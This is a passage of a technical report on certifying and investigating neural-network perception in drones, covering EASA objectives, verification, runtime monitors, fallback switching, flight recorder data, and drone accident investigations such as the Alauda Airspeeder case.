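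Engineers then convert the network to run on the flight computer, often with less precise numbers. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the conversion. EASA expects engineers to run the test set again on the converted model, repeat the checks on disturbances and adverse conditions, and explain any difference. For the pad network, they should compare decisions as well as scores, because a change of only 0.001 can turn 0.9496 into 0.9506, which counts towards the five high scores. EASA also notes that existing hardware guidance does not cover the peculiarities of graphics processors, which many drones would use for this work.

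EASA accepts that a model, particularly a neural network, can go through the whole W-shaped process and still be opaque. This is because the steps examine the data going in and the outputs coming out. A network that judged pads by their painted edges could pass every step if the edges were a good guide in all three data sets.

### What a proof covers

Tests cover only the images that engineers tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove a statement about every input in a stated range, such as "for every input *x* in region *X*, the output f(x) is below 0.95".

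Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output of a tiny network never exceeds 1.5. The network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, a − b), another computes max(0, b − a), and the output is their sum. Each neuron gives a value between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives a maximum of 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. But when *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second neuron gives zero and the output is at most 1. When *a* is smaller, the first neuron gives zero and the output is again at most 1. These are the only two cases, so the limit holds. Every neuron of this type can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰. Much of the research in this field is about ruling out most cases without examining them.

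The historical example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated a table of about 2 gigabytes that gives advice for combinations of positions and speeds. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in a few megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, about 13,000 weights and five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove that, within stated ranges, 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found a case where one network gave advice it should not have given, and some checks ran out of time.

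These proofs do not show that the networks reproduce the table. Werner and colleagues point out that compressing data with neural networks alone loses some of it. They describe a hybrid design, the Safety Net, that still saves memory but guarantees correct outputs.

ACAS Xu was unusually suitable for proof because its inputs have physical meanings, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges for five numbers. The pad network's inputs are 921,600 pixel values, and nobody can write "there is a bicycle on the pad" as ranges for those. An engineer could prove something narrower about this network, for example that changing each pixel of one particular picture by up to two brightness levels never raises the score to 0.95. EASA calls formal methods promising, but in its 2024 paper it considered them "limited to local evaluations" of this kind.

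Verification tools have become far more powerful since 2017. Their annual competition has included VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The proofs about such networks concern small changes to given pictures, so what is proved about the world has not grown in step with network size. Some drone software is larger still. Chen and colleagues list a model with 7 billion weights among those that turn pictures and instructions directly into actions.

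### Counting failure-free hours

If nobody can prove that the network is safe, the manufacturer might try to show it by flying. Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of having none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 hours, the manufacturer needs this chance to be no more than 5% at that rate:

T = ln(20) / 0.00001 ≈ 300,000 hours

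A fleet of 100 drones, each flying eight hours a day, would need 375 days without a failure, or 300,000 flight hours. One failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours. Retraining changes the weights, so the manufacturer would also have to argue that the hours flown before retraining still count.

Flight hours are a poor measure of how much the pad network has been tested, because it is idle for most of a flight. If a delivery takes 20 minutes, 300,000 hours contain 900,000 landings. If one pad in 1,000 is obstructed, only 900 of those landings test the network on an obstructed pad. If it succeeds in all 900, the same arithmetic shows that the drone wrongly descends onto fewer than about one obstructed pad in 300. The manufacturer could get that evidence much sooner by staging 900 landings with obstructed pads, if the obstacles and lighting were as varied as those in service.

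### Checking inputs, outputs and confidence

Four of EASA's objectives turn the limits into checks during flight. EXP-04 calls for an indication of confidence in the component's output, based on measurement or on an estimate of uncertainty. EXP-05 requires the system to monitor whether its inputs are inside the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. EXP-06 does the same for the limits on its outputs, and EXP-07 for the level of confidence. (EXP-08 adds the monitors' results to the data to be recorded.)

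The pad network may receive a picture unlike anything in its training set even when the sun, at 12°, and the wind, at 7 metres per second, are both within range. A distribution check compares the picture with the training pictures. An output check on the invented drone might reject a score that jumps from 0.20 to 0.98 in a tenth of a second, or one that is inconsistent with a rangefinder reading.

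Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic runway pictures. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the declared domain. The second measured brightness, saturation, detail and the number of edges, and rejected pictures with extreme values compared with the training set. The third checked the numbers just before the network's output and rejected combinations unlike those that had accompanied correct detections. Without monitors, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures, under a strict standard for how closely it had to locate the runway. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

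| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Network's errors caught | Error rate in the accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Appearance of the picture | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal numbers | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected two pictures in five, and the network was still wrong on 17.7% of those they accepted (last column). Rejecting pictures at random would have left the error rate at 20.2%, so the first two monitors hardly did better than chance on these pictures. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and they conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

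The appearance monitor did much better on degraded pictures. In the heaviest simulated fog, it rejected about 95% of them, and the errors left among those it accepted amounted to only 1.2% of all the pictures. But the network would have been right on about 70% of the rejected pictures. With medium "frosted blur", the monitor caught only about one error in six. It detects an unusual appearance, which is only sometimes a sign of error.

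Confidence checks have a different weakness, which is that their calibration depends on where the drone flies as well as on the network. A score is calibrated if, among frames that score about 0.95, about 95% really show a clear pad. Suppose that 90% of clear pads and 1% of obstructed pads score at least 0.95. If half of all pads are obstructed, a pad that scores this high has a 98.9% chance of being clear. At a street market where nine pads in ten are obstructed, the chance falls to 90.9%. A manufacturer therefore has to recheck calibration when an operator moves to a new kind of site, and should check dark pads, wet pads and other groups separately, because errors in one group can cancel out errors in another.

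### Five frames and other repeated checks

Requiring several high scores is a simple monitor, but the network tends to make the same errors on near-identical frames. Suppose the manufacturer improves the network until it wrongly scores an obstructed pad as clear in only 1% of frames. The chance of five false scores in a row is then 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, if the errors are independent, but 1% if they are completely shared. If even 1% of the false scores come from a cause that lasts through all five frames, such as low contrast, the chance is at least 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is a million times higher than with independent errors.

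The rule also allows repeated attempts. A drone that hovers over an obstructed pad for a minute collects 600 frames, and any five successive high scores will start the descent. The manufacturer should limit how long the drone may keep trying.

More evidence helps when it differs from the evidence already collected. *AeroBelief* (2026) reports 4,320 simulated tasks in which a drone had to confirm what it had detected. The drone made 1,314 false confirmations when a single detection was enough, but only 29 when it accumulated evidence. Accumulating evidence also raised true confirmations from 2,733 to 3,629, but required about 44% more observations per task. The drone moved between observations, whereas a drone can hardly move while taking five frames in 0.4 seconds. The pad drone could do the same by looking at the pad from three positions a few metres apart, although an obstacle the colour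 of the pad might look much the same from all of them.

Experiments on real faults show that false alarms rise quickly when a monitor is set to detect more faults. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for damaged drone propellers. It monitors hardware, not a learned component, but it involves the same trade-off between detection and false alarms. When set to detect 80% of faults, it raised false alarms in 20.4% of healthy cases. The false alarm rate rose to 46.0% at 90% detection and 69.4% at 95%. The paper also reports detecting 93.0% of cases of the larger type of damage with only 5% false alarms, which does not obviously fit with the other results. A likely reason is that the researchers set the threshold for this result using the same healthy flights they used to count false alarms. Anyone buying a monitor should ask for results from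 flights that were not used to set its threshold.

The computing delay can be very small. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts when a robot's learned controller is about to fail. Each decision took about 2 milliseconds on one processor core of a Jetson Orin Nano, and the descending pad drone would travel 4 millimetres in that time. False alarms stayed near a target of 10% of successful runs. The robots were not drones. The monitor worked best when it kept learning after deployment, giving the failing run a higher risk than the successful one in 85.0% of comparisons, against 75.5% for a fixed version. That gain would be hard to use in an aircraft, because EASA's 2024 paper does not accept online learning.

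### Switching to a fallback

A monitor makes the drone safer only if it triggers a safe response. ASTM International's standard F3269, first published in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft, describes the usual arrangement. A complex function, such as a learned component, normally controls the aircraft. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with fixed limits, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if the aircraft approaches them. The manufacturer concentrates its assurance on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which are simple enough for conventional methods. It has to set limits that leave enough time for recovery. If the drone is descending at 2 metres per second, takes one second to detect a problem and needs 3 metres to stop, the margin must be at least 5 metres.

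*Fly0* (2026) gives an example from physical flights. Its drone follows spoken-style instructions, using a separate service to identify the target. If an update is late, the drone keeps flying towards the last known position for up to 4 seconds, then hovers. If the service is unavailable for more than 10 seconds, the drone returns home or makes an assisted landing. If an update suddenly moves the target's position a long way in a scene with several similar objects, the drone waits for confirmation from other viewpoints. Most of these rules check the age of the information, so a fresh but wrong position would pass unless it triggered the check for sudden jumps.

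Hovering to collect more evidence is a natural fallback for the pad drone, but its benefit is uncertain. In a separate simulated trial, *AeroBelief* added observations when the drone went into its fallback. Successes rose from 36 to 41 out of 48 for one controller and from 36 to 40 for another, but these differences could be due to chance. The drone made nearly 10 more observations per task, which used more time and battery power.

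A monitor with too many false alarms can make the drone more dangerous, because the fallbacks it triggers can also end in accidents. In an example with invented numbers for the drone, it makes a million landings and one pad in 1,000 is obstructed. If it would wrongly descend onto 1% of the obstructed pads, it would hit 10 obstacles. If a monitor catches half of these but also interrupts 2% of good landings, and one interrupted flight in 10,000 ends in a crash on the way home, the monitor prevents five collisions and causes about two crashes. If it interrupted 31% of good landings, the share of pictures that the three runway monitors wrongly rejected, it would cause about 31 crashes. Hitting a child is worse than crashing in a field, but a manufacturer should still do this calculation with its own figures before adding a monitor.

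### Can limits replace explanations?

The case for relying on limits is strongest where a conventional device can measure the danger directly. Suppose a network steers the drone along a corridor, and simple code takes over whenever the drone comes within 10 metres of the edge. If the position measurement, the code and the recovery manoeuvre all work, the drone stays in the corridor whatever the network does. Explaining the steering would add nothing to that argument. After a breach, an investigator could concentrate on those three parts, which all trace to written requirements. EASA's framework leaves room for this approach, with a block of measures for the risk that remains when nobody can fully open the "black box". Defenders of limits can also point out that explanations did not help people catch more errors in the experiment with cyberattack alerts, whereas a geofence does not depend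 on anybody's judgement.

A manufacturer should not assume that good limits will reduce the evidence required for the network itself. Until there is more experience, EASA's 2024 paper rules out any reduction in the assurance level of items inside the learned component.

The argument is much weaker for perception. The safe limit for the pad network is "do not descend onto an obstacle", and the drone needs perception to tell whether it is about to break that limit. Dario and colleagues observe that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks that could serve as an independent check. A rangefinder is a partial check that would probably stop the drone above a child or an upright bicycle but might miss a flat bag or a cable.

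The declared limits may also be wrong, because a manufacturer can only list conditions it has thought of. Suppose every training pad had a white edge and the network came to rely on it. The coverage count has no box for edge colour, and no monitor checks it. When a customer first used a yellow-edged pad, the drone would be outside its real limits but inside the written ones. An explanation method that exposed the reliance on white edges would give the manufacturer a reason to add the condition before approval. Broader testing could find the same problem, but only if the tests happened to include pads with other edges.

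Other errors occur well inside correct limits. In the invented accident, the light, wind and height could all have been acceptable, the picture could have looked ordinary, and the scores were high, so perhaps none of the checks that EASA asks for would have tripped. Dario and colleagues think the reasons for such errors can rarely be understood from the input alone, and their three monitors missed more than half of the network's errors. A manufacturer may be able to show that these errors are rare enough to accept, but that would not explain to an investigator why one happened or help the manufacturer decide whether to change the camera, the data or the threshold.

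When a fallback is unsafe, the operator also has to know why the monitor tripped to decide whether the interruption was worth the risk. Engineers can act on a clear reason such as "Sun below 10°", but not on "Internal numbers outside the usual range". In the runway experiment, the monitors that checked readable conditions were barely better than chance at picking out the network's errors on ordinary pictures. The monitor that used the network's internal numbers was the most selective but the hardest to explain.

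## Recording what an investigator will need

An investigator can find out why a monitor tripped, or why none did, only if the drone or its ground station saved the readings. Large aeroplanes must carry crash-protected flight recorders, which mainly capture physical measurements such as speed and altitude. Many small drones carry only a memory card. The manufacturer of a learned component therefore has to decide what to record, where to keep it and how somebody else will read it.

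### Three uses for the same data

EASA's 2024 concept paper gives three purposes for recording. The operator needs data to monitor the safety of its flights, for example to see whether remote pilots use the stop button as intended. The designer needs data from everyday service to check that the component still behaves as expected and that its inputs have not drifted from those assumed in the operational design domain. Investigators need data to reconstruct what happened before an accident or serious incident.

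The operator and the designer need records of many ordinary flights. They can download these after landing, so EASA does not ask for crash protection. An investigator needs a complete record of the flight that ended in an accident. A single recorder can serve all three, but a manufacturer that designs it to track trends may save too little for the investigator. A daily average of the pad network's scores might show the designer that the network was becoming less certain, but it would be no use to someone investigating a crash.

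EASA adds that sending the component's data to a dedicated recorder is often better than storing it in the component. One advantage is that a fault in the network's computer is less likely to destroy the evidence of that fault.

### What EXP-08 and EXP-09 ask for

Objective EXP-08 adds the monitors' results to the data recorded for routine safety monitoring, not to the data recorded for accidents. A manufacturer with two recorders could therefore follow the wording and keep these results only in the unprotected one, but it should keep them in both.

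Under EXP-09, a broader objective, the applicant should provide the means to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain how the system behaved and interacted with its user. EASA proposes five means of compliance, or ways for an applicant to show that it has met the objective.

Under EXP-09-1, recording starts automatically before or when the system begins operating, and stops when or after it finishes. For the invented drone, recording should stop after the system finishes, once the drone has been still on the ground for some time. If it stopped with the network's last score, the last picture might come from 30 metres up, and nobody could tell whether the obstacle arrived during the 15 seconds of descent.

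EXP-09-2 and EXP-09-3 cover routine monitoring. The data should reveal any deviation from expected behaviour, including when it happened, what kind it was and how severe it was. The data should also include the inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. The people monitoring should have timely access to the data and be able to process data from long periods automatically.

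Under EXP-09-4, the data recorded for accidents should be enough to reconstruct the whole sequence of inputs and outputs, whether or not the system noticed a deviation. This matters in the invented accident, where five high scores in a row looked like normal operation. The data should also show when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down, which may require recordings of voices or of the user's workstation. If the video link froze during the descent, the drone's own record would still contain a good picture of the pad, and only a recording at the ground station would show that the pilot was looking at an old image.

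EXP-09-5 covers data recovery. For an airborne system, EASA wants a crashworthy memory on board that keeps its contents for a long time without power, along with means of finding the wreck and reading damaged memory. The applicant should also supply the tools and documents needed to convert the data into a form a person can analyse.

These objectives date from 2024, but an applicant can reasonably design to them now because EASA's terms of reference for the AI rulemaking base the work on the same concept paper. EASA's resulting 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to AI Act requirements that include record-keeping. At level 3, which EASA's 2026 draft adds, there is less user interaction to record, or none, so investigators have to rely more on the record of inputs and outputs. EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities also ask how an applicant will detect cyber threats and misuse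 in service, which would be another reason to record commands and software changes.

The general standards for the AI Act may lead manufacturers to record less. The record-keeping chapter of *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, starts with the concept of an "event" and then sets requirements for identifying events. An event log is useful for monitoring, but software can log only what it identifies as an event, and the drone in the invented example did not identify its mistake.

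### A minimum record

In 2017, before EASA published its guidance, the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box" to continuously record their sensor readings and relevant internal states. They wanted it to help establish responsibility for accidents as well as their causes. A safety investigation does not assign responsibility, but it needs much the same data.

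The most detailed proposal for drones is ASSURE's *A55 Identify Flight Recorder Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration* (2024), a study by a group of American universities for the FAA. For highly automated drones, ASSURE recommends recording all the inputs available to a machine-learning system, its outputs, and the exact configuration of every model and algorithm. An investigator who has both the inputs and the outputs can tell a faulty sensor from a faulty decision.

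ASSURE does not call for recording any of this at its three lowest levels of automation, on the grounds that a pilot should always be able to intervene before a crash. A pilot who supervises several drones may not always be able to. A manufacturer that classed the hypothetical drone as "remotely operated" could choose not to record the camera frames, even though the network alone decides when to descend.

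The following record would meet the needs of an investigation into a learned component.

| Item | On the invented drone | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, or a justified reduction of them | Every frame the network scored, and frames from the descent | Was the obstacle visible, and does the network give the same score again? |
| Outputs and confidence | Every score at full precision, and the counter's value | Did five successive scores really reach 0.95? |
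| Monitor states | Each monitor's reading, its threshold and whether it tripped | Did the monitors miss the problem, or did the fallback fail? |
| Model version and hash of the weights | A 32-byte fingerprint of the weights file | Is the network in the laboratory the one that flew? |
| Software configuration | Versions and settings of the camera, image-processing and flight-control software | Did something outside the network change the picture or the decision? |
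| Synchronised clocks | One time reference for the drone and the ground station | What happened first? |
| Random seeds | Starting values of any random-number generators | Can engineers repeat the same calculation? |
| Operator commands | Commands as sent and as received, and what the pilot's screen showed | Did the pilot try to stop the descent, and did the command arrive? |

ASSURE leaves the recording rate for cameras "TBD" and calls for research into it. With the pad network, the descent depends on five successive scores, so the recorder has to save every frame that the network scored. Saving every other frame would lose two or three of the five frames.

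A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing a single weight would almost certainly change the hash, so a match shows that the manufacturer's archived file is the one that flew. Investigators can't recreate the weights from the hash, so the manufacturer has to archive every version it releases. If the component learned online, the drone would also have to save its updates or transmit a selection of them.

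Small clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. ASSURE found that some small drones store pictures and flight data in separate memories. Suppose the clock for the pictures is 0.3 seconds ahead of the clock for the commands. At 10 frames a second, that is three frames, so a descend command sent after the fifth high score would seem to have been sent after the second. The investigator might then look for a fault in a counter that had worked correctly.

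The pad network makes no random choices when it scores a frame, so it needs no seed. A planner that tries random routes does need one, because an unrecorded random choice can make a later replay diverge from the flight. Neither the drone's record of commands nor the ground station's is complete on its own. ASSURE recommends recording at both ends of an automated data link, since a message can be lost on the way.

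### The data budget

The pictures take up nearly all the space. At one byte per colour value, a frame occupies 921,600 bytes. Recording ten frames a second produces 9.2 MB per second, or about 11 GB over a 20-minute flight.

Suppose the drone has a radio link that carries 1 Mbit/s, or 125,000 bytes a second. The camera produces data about 74 times as fast. A single frame would take 7.4 seconds to send, and all the frames from the flight would take more than 24 hours.

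Storing the pictures on board is much easier. ASSURE puts the largest micro-SD cards at 2 TB, enough for about 180 such flights, so limited capacity is a weak reason for leaving out the network's inputs. The main difficulty is that the complete record exists only on the drone until somebody downloads it, and it may be lost if the drone burns or sinks.

The manufacturer can also record less of the flight. The pad network works only near the pad, so a recording might cover a minute of hovering, the 15-second descent and 15 seconds on the ground. These 90 seconds take up about 830 MB. This recording would be too short if another learned component used the same camera to avoid wires and buildings on the way.

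Everything else in the minimum record is small. Even a generous 1,000 bytes per frame for scores, monitor states, times and commands comes to 80 kbit/s, or 8% of the link. The drone can send these values as it flies and also keep a copy. If the drone were never found, the investigator would still have the scores, but not the pictures that produced them.

### Making the pictures smaller

Sending every frame over the link would mean compressing each one to 12,500 bytes. Lossless compression, which restores every pixel exactly, cannot make ordinary photographs nearly that small. Lossy video compression can, but partly by discarding faint detail, which in the invented accident may be the obstacle. A compressed frame might also score 0.94 where the original scored 0.97, so an engineer who reran the network on it would fail to reproduce the error.

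A manufacturer that wants to justify lossy compression should compress its test pictures, score them again and count how many scores cross the 0.95 threshold in either direction. Alternatively, the drone could compress and decompress each frame before passing it to the network. The saved picture would then match the network's input, provided that decompression gives identical pixels on the ground. This would require extra computing on every frame and might make the network less accurate. The investigator would also lose the original picture, and so could not check whether the compression had hidden the obstacle.

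An event-triggered buffer keeps full-quality data, but only for short periods. The recorder continually overwrites its temporary memory so that it holds only the last few seconds, and copies these to permanent memory when an event triggers it. Cars use this method. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a draft requirement for recorders with room for at least five events. The triggers include a deceleration of more than 3.25 m/s² for 0.7 seconds and the activation of a safety system.

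A crash is a bad trigger for saving a drone's buffered frames. A 30-second buffer holds 276 MB, which takes about 5.5 seconds to copy at 50 MB a second. If the impact disconnects the battery, the temporary memory loses its contents before the copy is finished. A monitor's alarm may not work either, because perhaps no monitor tripped in the invented accident. The descend command would work, since it comes before the danger and occurs on every delivery. Whatever the trigger, the buffer loses events that do not set it off, including some the designer would want to know about, such as a false high score that lasted only four frames.

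The drone could instead save features, the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a picture. If one layer produces 512 numbers of 4 bytes each, a frame needs about 2 KB and the stream takes 164 kbit/s, about a sixth of the link. Engineers could rerun the later layers from these numbers, or search for training pictures with similar ones. But they could not see the pad, brighten the obstacle or try a different network on the same scene. If the early layers had lost the obstacle, the saved features would look like those of a clear pad. The features also can't be interpreted without the exact version of the network that produced them.

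For the invented drone, the best compromise is probably to keep the original frames on board from the approach until after the landing, and to send the scores, monitor states and commands over the link. The ground station should also save the compressed live picture it already receives for the pilot. This uses no extra bandwidth and preserves what the pilot saw, which may matter more than the original frames if investigators need to know why nobody pressed the stop button.

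### Recorder standards and small drones

EASA asks for a "crashworthy" memory, so the kind of crash it should survive has to be defined. Standards for crewed aircraft define this exactly, with EUROCAE's ED-112 covering traditional recorders and its ED-155 covering lightweight ones. ASSURE compared their requirements for recorders fixed to the aircraft with the ratings of micro-SD cards, which it found in all 15 common small drones it examined.

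| Hazard | ED-112 | ED-155 | Micro-SD cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact shock | 3,400 g for 6.5 ms | 1,000 g for about 5 ms | 1,500 g for 0.5 ms |
| Crushing | 2,270 kg for 5 minutes | 460 kg for 5 minutes | No rating |
| Intense fire | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | No rating |
| Lower heat | 260°C for 10 hours | No requirement | Up to 85°C |

The cards were tougher than their ratings in some ways. ASSURE tested cards from two manufacturers, and every card it heated to 200°C for 10 minutes could still be read. None failed under a flat plate at loads below about 1,390 kg, but some failed under a rounded point at only 16 kg. None of the crushed or punctured cards showed visible damage, so an investigator can't tell from a card's appearance whether its data survived.

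ASSURE also simulated 41 crashes of small drones. In 33 of them, the average acceleration over half a millisecond exceeded the cards' 1,500 g rating. The highest figures were 9,800 g for a small quadcopter and 17,500 g for a 25 kg fixed-wing drone. ASSURE did not subject real cards to such shocks and suggests that the rating may be too conservative for these crashes, so the cards might have survived. Even so, a manufacturer can't treat the card's data sheet as evidence of crashworthiness. The sockets that hold the cards offer no crash or fire protection either.

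In April 2024, ASSURE found no standard that set survivability requirements for drone recorders. That has since changed. In August, EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) announced the release of ED-350, a standard for recording systems in "advanced air mobility". It covers data on board the aircraft and at the control station, as well as information about the command link. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for WG-118* (2025), the notice for the draft, includes uncrewed aircraft in advanced air mobility and states that the scale of the recording system should depend on the type of operation. The lightweight standard also has a new edition, ED-155A. According to EUROCAE's *New Publication* notice for that edition, a review of the old text found gaps in its coverage of image recording, electrically powered aircraft and the transmission of flight data.

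An obligation to fit a recorder would have to come from an operating rule or the conditions of a particular authorisation, not from a published standard alone. But ED-350 gives the maker of a small drone a recognised standard to propose when an authority asks what "crashworthy" means. It also treats the aircraft, link and control station as one recording system, which suits a drone better than a standard for a single recorder.

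ASSURE reports that some small drones can fly with no recorder. The invented drone should be unable to take off if its card is missing, full or unreadable.

### Data that nobody can decode

An investigator may learn very little from a recorder that survives intact, because it stores raw numbers that somebody has to convert into metres, degrees or scores. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU) had difficulties with raw flight-recorder data during an investigation. In *Safety Recommendation IRLD2025006* (2025), it asked EASA to review the recorder systems approved for large helicopters since 2009 under older certification requirements, and to correct any gaps in how operators handle and preserve recordings.

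EASA replied in January 2026 that it already knew the problem well. It had published a safety bulletin on it in 2009. Since June 2021, its guidance for new large helicopters has called for proper decoding documents, which cost little to write during development. The lack of such documents had become a problem for a whole fleet, but EASA had judged it disproportionate to require changes to recorders that were already certified. After the Irish recommendation, it began a review with the companies that hold the older approvals, and it expects to report the outcome by the end of 2026.

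A learned component makes this kind of trouble more likely because more depends on exact values. Suppose the invented drone stores each score in a single byte, and the investigator finds 243. If the software multiplied the score by 255, the score was 0.953 and counted towards a descent. If it multiplied by 256, the score was 0.949 and should have reset the counter. Without the document that gives the multiplier, the investigator can't tell whether the network gave a false high score or the counter failed.

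Drones also lack a common file format, and ASSURE found that some models encode their flight data, which makes the data harder to recover after an accident. ASSURE recommends a standard format for all manufacturers. Until one exists, each software release should come with a description of every field, its units and its scaling, together with a sample file whose correct values are known. The manufacturer can test these documents by giving them to an outside engineer with the data from an ordinary flight. The documents are adequate only if the engineer can reconstruct the five scores and the descend command without further help from the manufacturer.

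### Privacy and weight

The original frames are the most useful part of the record and also the most intrusive, because a drone that films every delivery collects pictures of gardens, windows and customers. Encrypting the frames, restricting who can open them and deleting them soon after an uneventful flight is safer than blurring faces before storage. Blurred frames no longer match the network's input, and the blurred person may be the obstacle that the network missed. If the frames are encrypted, the investigator needs the decryption key as well as the decoding documents, so somebody other than the pilot must keep a copy of the key off the drone.

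Early deletion conflicts with the designer's need to watch for drift over months. The designer can keep the scores, monitor states and image statistics such as average brightness for much longer, plus a small sample of pictures. With most of the pictures deleted, the designer will miss some slow changes. For example, brightness alone might not reveal that customers were gradually switching to a new style of pad.

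Weight is a harder problem. ASSURE found protected lightweight recorders on the market but left them out of its study because they were too large for the most common small drones. If a protected memory weighed 200 grams, a drone that could lift 2 kg would lose a tenth of its payload capacity. Some of the parcels it could no longer carry would need extra flights, and each extra flight adds a risk of an accident.

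The same argument has come up over light aircraft with pilots on board. When EASA consulted on in-flight recorders for these aircraft, one national authority objected that the cost was unjustified for low-risk work such as aerial photography. A maker of small drones could likewise argue that a bare card is enough for flights over empty fields. The argument is weaker for the invented drone, because it descends towards places where customers may be standing and its card holds the only original versions of the images the network processed.

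## What investigations of drone accidents have been able to establish

Independent investigators get recorded data only if an authority decides to investigate, and authorities often don't investigate small-drone crashes. The law defines which crashes count as accidents, and the authority chooses how much effort to put into each. In the real cases below, investigators usually established what the aircraft did but had more trouble establishing why. They often found serious failures in how a company had prepared the flight. In their published findings, the investigators never named a learned component as a cause, although some of the aircraft may have carried one.

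### Which crashes the authorities investigate

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, requires the state where an accident happens to open an investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains the annex, which covers drones only if they have a design or operational approval. *Accident and Serious Incident Reports* (2024), on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, reproduces the definitions from the EU's version, Regulation (EU) No 996/2010. For a drone, these cover the period from when the aircraft is ready to move for a flight until it has come to rest and its main propulsion has shut down. An event in that period is an accident if the drone kills or seriously injures somebody, goes missing, or suffers damage that affects its strength or flight and would normally need a major repair. Damage to the propellers alone does not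 count. A serious incident is an event in which an accident was highly probable.

An EU authority may decline to investigate if nobody has died or been seriously injured and the drone is a type that needs no certificate or declaration. Whether an authority must investigate an accident involving the hypothetical drone therefore depends on what is on the pad.

| Result of the descent | Likely classification in the EU |
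|---|---|
| The drone seriously injures a child | Accident, which the authority has to investigate |
| The drone hits a bicycle and breaks one of its own rotor arms | Accident, which the authority may be free to leave alone |
| The drone hits a bicycle and breaks only its propellers | Incident or serious incident |
| The pilot stops the drone 10 metres above the bicycle | Incident, or serious incident if a crash was highly probable |

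The network makes the same error in all four rows. The milder outcomes are probably much more common and would give the designer an early warning, but an outside investigator is unlikely to see them.

The US definition of a drone accident covers death, serious injury, and substantial damage to a drone that has an airworthiness certificate or approval. Until 2022, the damage criterion applied only to drones of 300 pounds or more, which would have excluded aircraft like Amazon's MK30, a delivery drone with a maximum weight of 82 pounds. Less serious events still fall outside the definition. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes an MK30 that clipped an internet cable in Waco in November 2025 as it climbed away from a customer's garden. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, called this a "non-action event" and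 left it to the FAA.

The United Kingdom kept the EU regulation and has its own regulations from 2018. Its Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) sends inspectors to some accidents and investigates others by correspondence with the operator. It only records the rest, based largely on the operator's account, and warns that it can't assure the accuracy of these records. An accident may only be recorded even if it injures a bystander. In one such case, in August 2025, a drone hit a telegraph cable during an emergency response and then struck a member of the public, who needed hospital care for a hand injury (AAIB, 2026).

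### The order of work, and an aircraft with no recorder

Investigators secure the evidence, build a timeline, form hypotheses, test them and make recommendations. They often have to return to an earlier step when a test gives an unexpected result. The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) illustrates the whole sequence well, partly because so much went wrong at the start.

On 4 July 2019, a remote pilot was demonstrating a 95 kg prototype of a racing quadcopter to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. He lost control after about 65 seconds. A colleague tried the "kill switch", a separate radio link meant to stop the motors, but it had no effect. The quadcopter climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down. The aircraft then fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses and injured nobody. Its controls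 had no learned component. The pilot steered it by radio, and simple software kept it level.

Before the AAIB's inspectors arrived, the operator's staff had removed the main battery and disconnected wires from the flight-control board. The battery was getting warm, so they later took it apart and disposed of the cells before the AAIB could examine them. Making a damaged lithium battery safe is reasonable, but it can destroy evidence, so someone should photograph everything first. If the aircraft has a learned component, the investigator should also immediately ask the manufacturer to preserve the model file and the ground station's data, and to suspend automatic updates that could overwrite them.

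**Building a timeline.** The aircraft had no flight recorder, and the rules did not require one, but it carried two cameras and spectators filmed the flight. A forensic video specialist matched runway markings in the footage to survey data and calculated the aircraft's position to within about 5 metres during the display. The aircraft reached 25 metres per second, when the limit was 11. The video showed the aircraft's movements but not the commands it received or the strength of its radio signal.

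The climb was consistent with a lost radio link, because the software was designed to hold the last throttle setting and level the aircraft if the link failed. The link could have failed for several reasons. The transmitter was set to 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power used on all the earlier flights in Australia, although the AAIB expected even that to be enough for the distance. The aluminium airframe might have shielded the control box from the signal, which the operator had checked by carrying the box around the airfield outside the airframe. The radio receiver was in pieces, probably from the impact.

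Two parts had come off the kill switch's circuit board. When the inspectors reattached them, the switch worked every time, but this ruled out little because nobody could tell whether the parts had come off in the air or on the ground. A specialist then compared the circuit boards with an industry workmanship standard and found that they did not meet the requirements of even its least demanding class.

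The AAIB said it could not establish the exact cause of the loss of control because there was no onboard recording. In its own report, the operator attributed the loss of control to a frequency conflict, probably due to incorrect radio settings. This explanation is plausible but unproven.

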